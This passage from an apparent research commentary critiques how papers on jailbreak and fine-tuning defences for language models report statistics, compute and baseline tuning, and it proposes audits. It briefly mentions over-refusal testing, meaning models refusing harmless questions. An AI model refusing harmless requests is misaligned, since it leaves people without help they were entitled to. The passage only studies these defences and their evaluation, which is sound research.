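One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Li and colleagues answered no, explaining that rerunning all their experiments several times would take a huge amount of time and compute. But they present SafeReAct as lightweight, and one training run takes 300 steps on a single A100, so they could probably have repeated it a few times on at least one model.

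It is easy to answer "no" on the checklist because, under its instructions, that answer is generally not a reason for rejection. One example of an acceptable explanation in the instructions is that "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive".

Yu and colleagues answered yes. They disclose that each row of their main tables comes from a single run, that they trained three seeds for only one of their three models, and that the results on unseen attackers also come from single runs. But under the instructions, "yes" is only for papers that report uncertainty at least for the experiments behind their main claims, and resistance to unseen attackers is one of DACE's main claims. Someone counting the answers would record DACE as meeting the standard, though "partly" would be more accurate.

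Both papers also state in their checklists that they give enough information about computing resources, including running time. The SafeReAct paper lists the GPU and the number of training steps but not the running time. The DACE checklist refers readers to an appendix for the total compute, including exploratory runs. That appendix describes the hardware and the extra work per round but gives no total.

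The checklist answers are therefore an unreliable count of how many papers meet these standards, even leaving baselines aside. The checklist includes a question about how the researchers chose their hyperparameters, and the answer for both papers was yes. But it has no separate question about baselines, so a paper can describe its own method's settings in full and leave out the baselines' settings. A question about how many settings the researchers tried for each method would take a minute to answer, and it would give conferences a yearly record of those numbers, which neither survey measured.

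### Why researchers leave baselines untuned

Compute is part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues report an average of 10 GPU-hours for training on a 7-billion-parameter model. If PolicyAlign and its four trained baselines each take that much, training all five once takes 50 GPU-hours, or $100 at $2 an hour. Trying 20 settings for each method and then training each with five new seeds takes 1,250 GPU-hours, or $2,500, and testing adds more. The same plan for the 14-billion-parameter model would cost about $4,000.

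A student may not have that much to spend, but a large company does, so limited compute is a better explanation when small groups test so few settings than when large ones do. Most of the PolicyAlign team works at Alibaba. Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase trained about 165 defended models for their main comparison and 500 more for their search.

Incentives probably matter as well, although none of these papers measures them. Improving a rival method takes researchers time and money, and it makes their own result look smaller. Reviewers can easily see that a rival is missing from a table, but they can't see how many settings the researchers tried. Adding another badly tuned rival is therefore safer for researchers than tuning the ones they have.

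Reviewers can still get additional results when they know what to ask for. Li and colleagues tested SafeReAct on a financial model during peer review. Their over-refusal test seems to come from the same stage, since the text still contains a promise to add the results "to the revision". That test covers only SafeReAct, so readers can't tell whether competing methods refuse more or fewer harmless questions.

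Scattered code makes fair comparisons slower. Each method tends to come with its own training program, data and judge, and may not work properly in someone else's software. Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence in a single framework, but left LAT and Booster out of their search because of training problems. New methods also appear quickly, and one relevant defence came out in September 2026, after they had run their evaluation.

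### What a proper count would require

Reading papers would answer only some of the open questions, because two of the four papers in the table don't state whether anyone tuned the competing methods. Using language models to read the papers would save labor, but in Yang and Wang's audit of engineering articles, two models often gave different answers about whether a baseline was weak. Authors could supply the missing details in a checklist or in reply to an auditor.

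Finding out whether untuned baselines changed the results would require retraining them. AI agents could perhaps do much of the code repair and run many of the tuning searches, which would reduce the human time audits take but not the compute. An auditor would also have to check that each rebuilt baseline matched its published scores and that no search had stopped too early at the edge of its range. Otherwise, the audit's own baselines could be weak.

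A modest audit could start with widely used methods such as circuit breakers. In two of the four papers, circuit breakers gave some models little or no protection but clearly helped others, and the one search for better settings greatly improved their score. Training 20 versions on each of five common models would take 100 runs. The original paper reports 20 minutes per run on one A100, so training would take about 33 GPU-hours and cost about $67, though testing the models against strong attacks would cost far more. Later papers could then use the best settings for each model instead of the published defaults.
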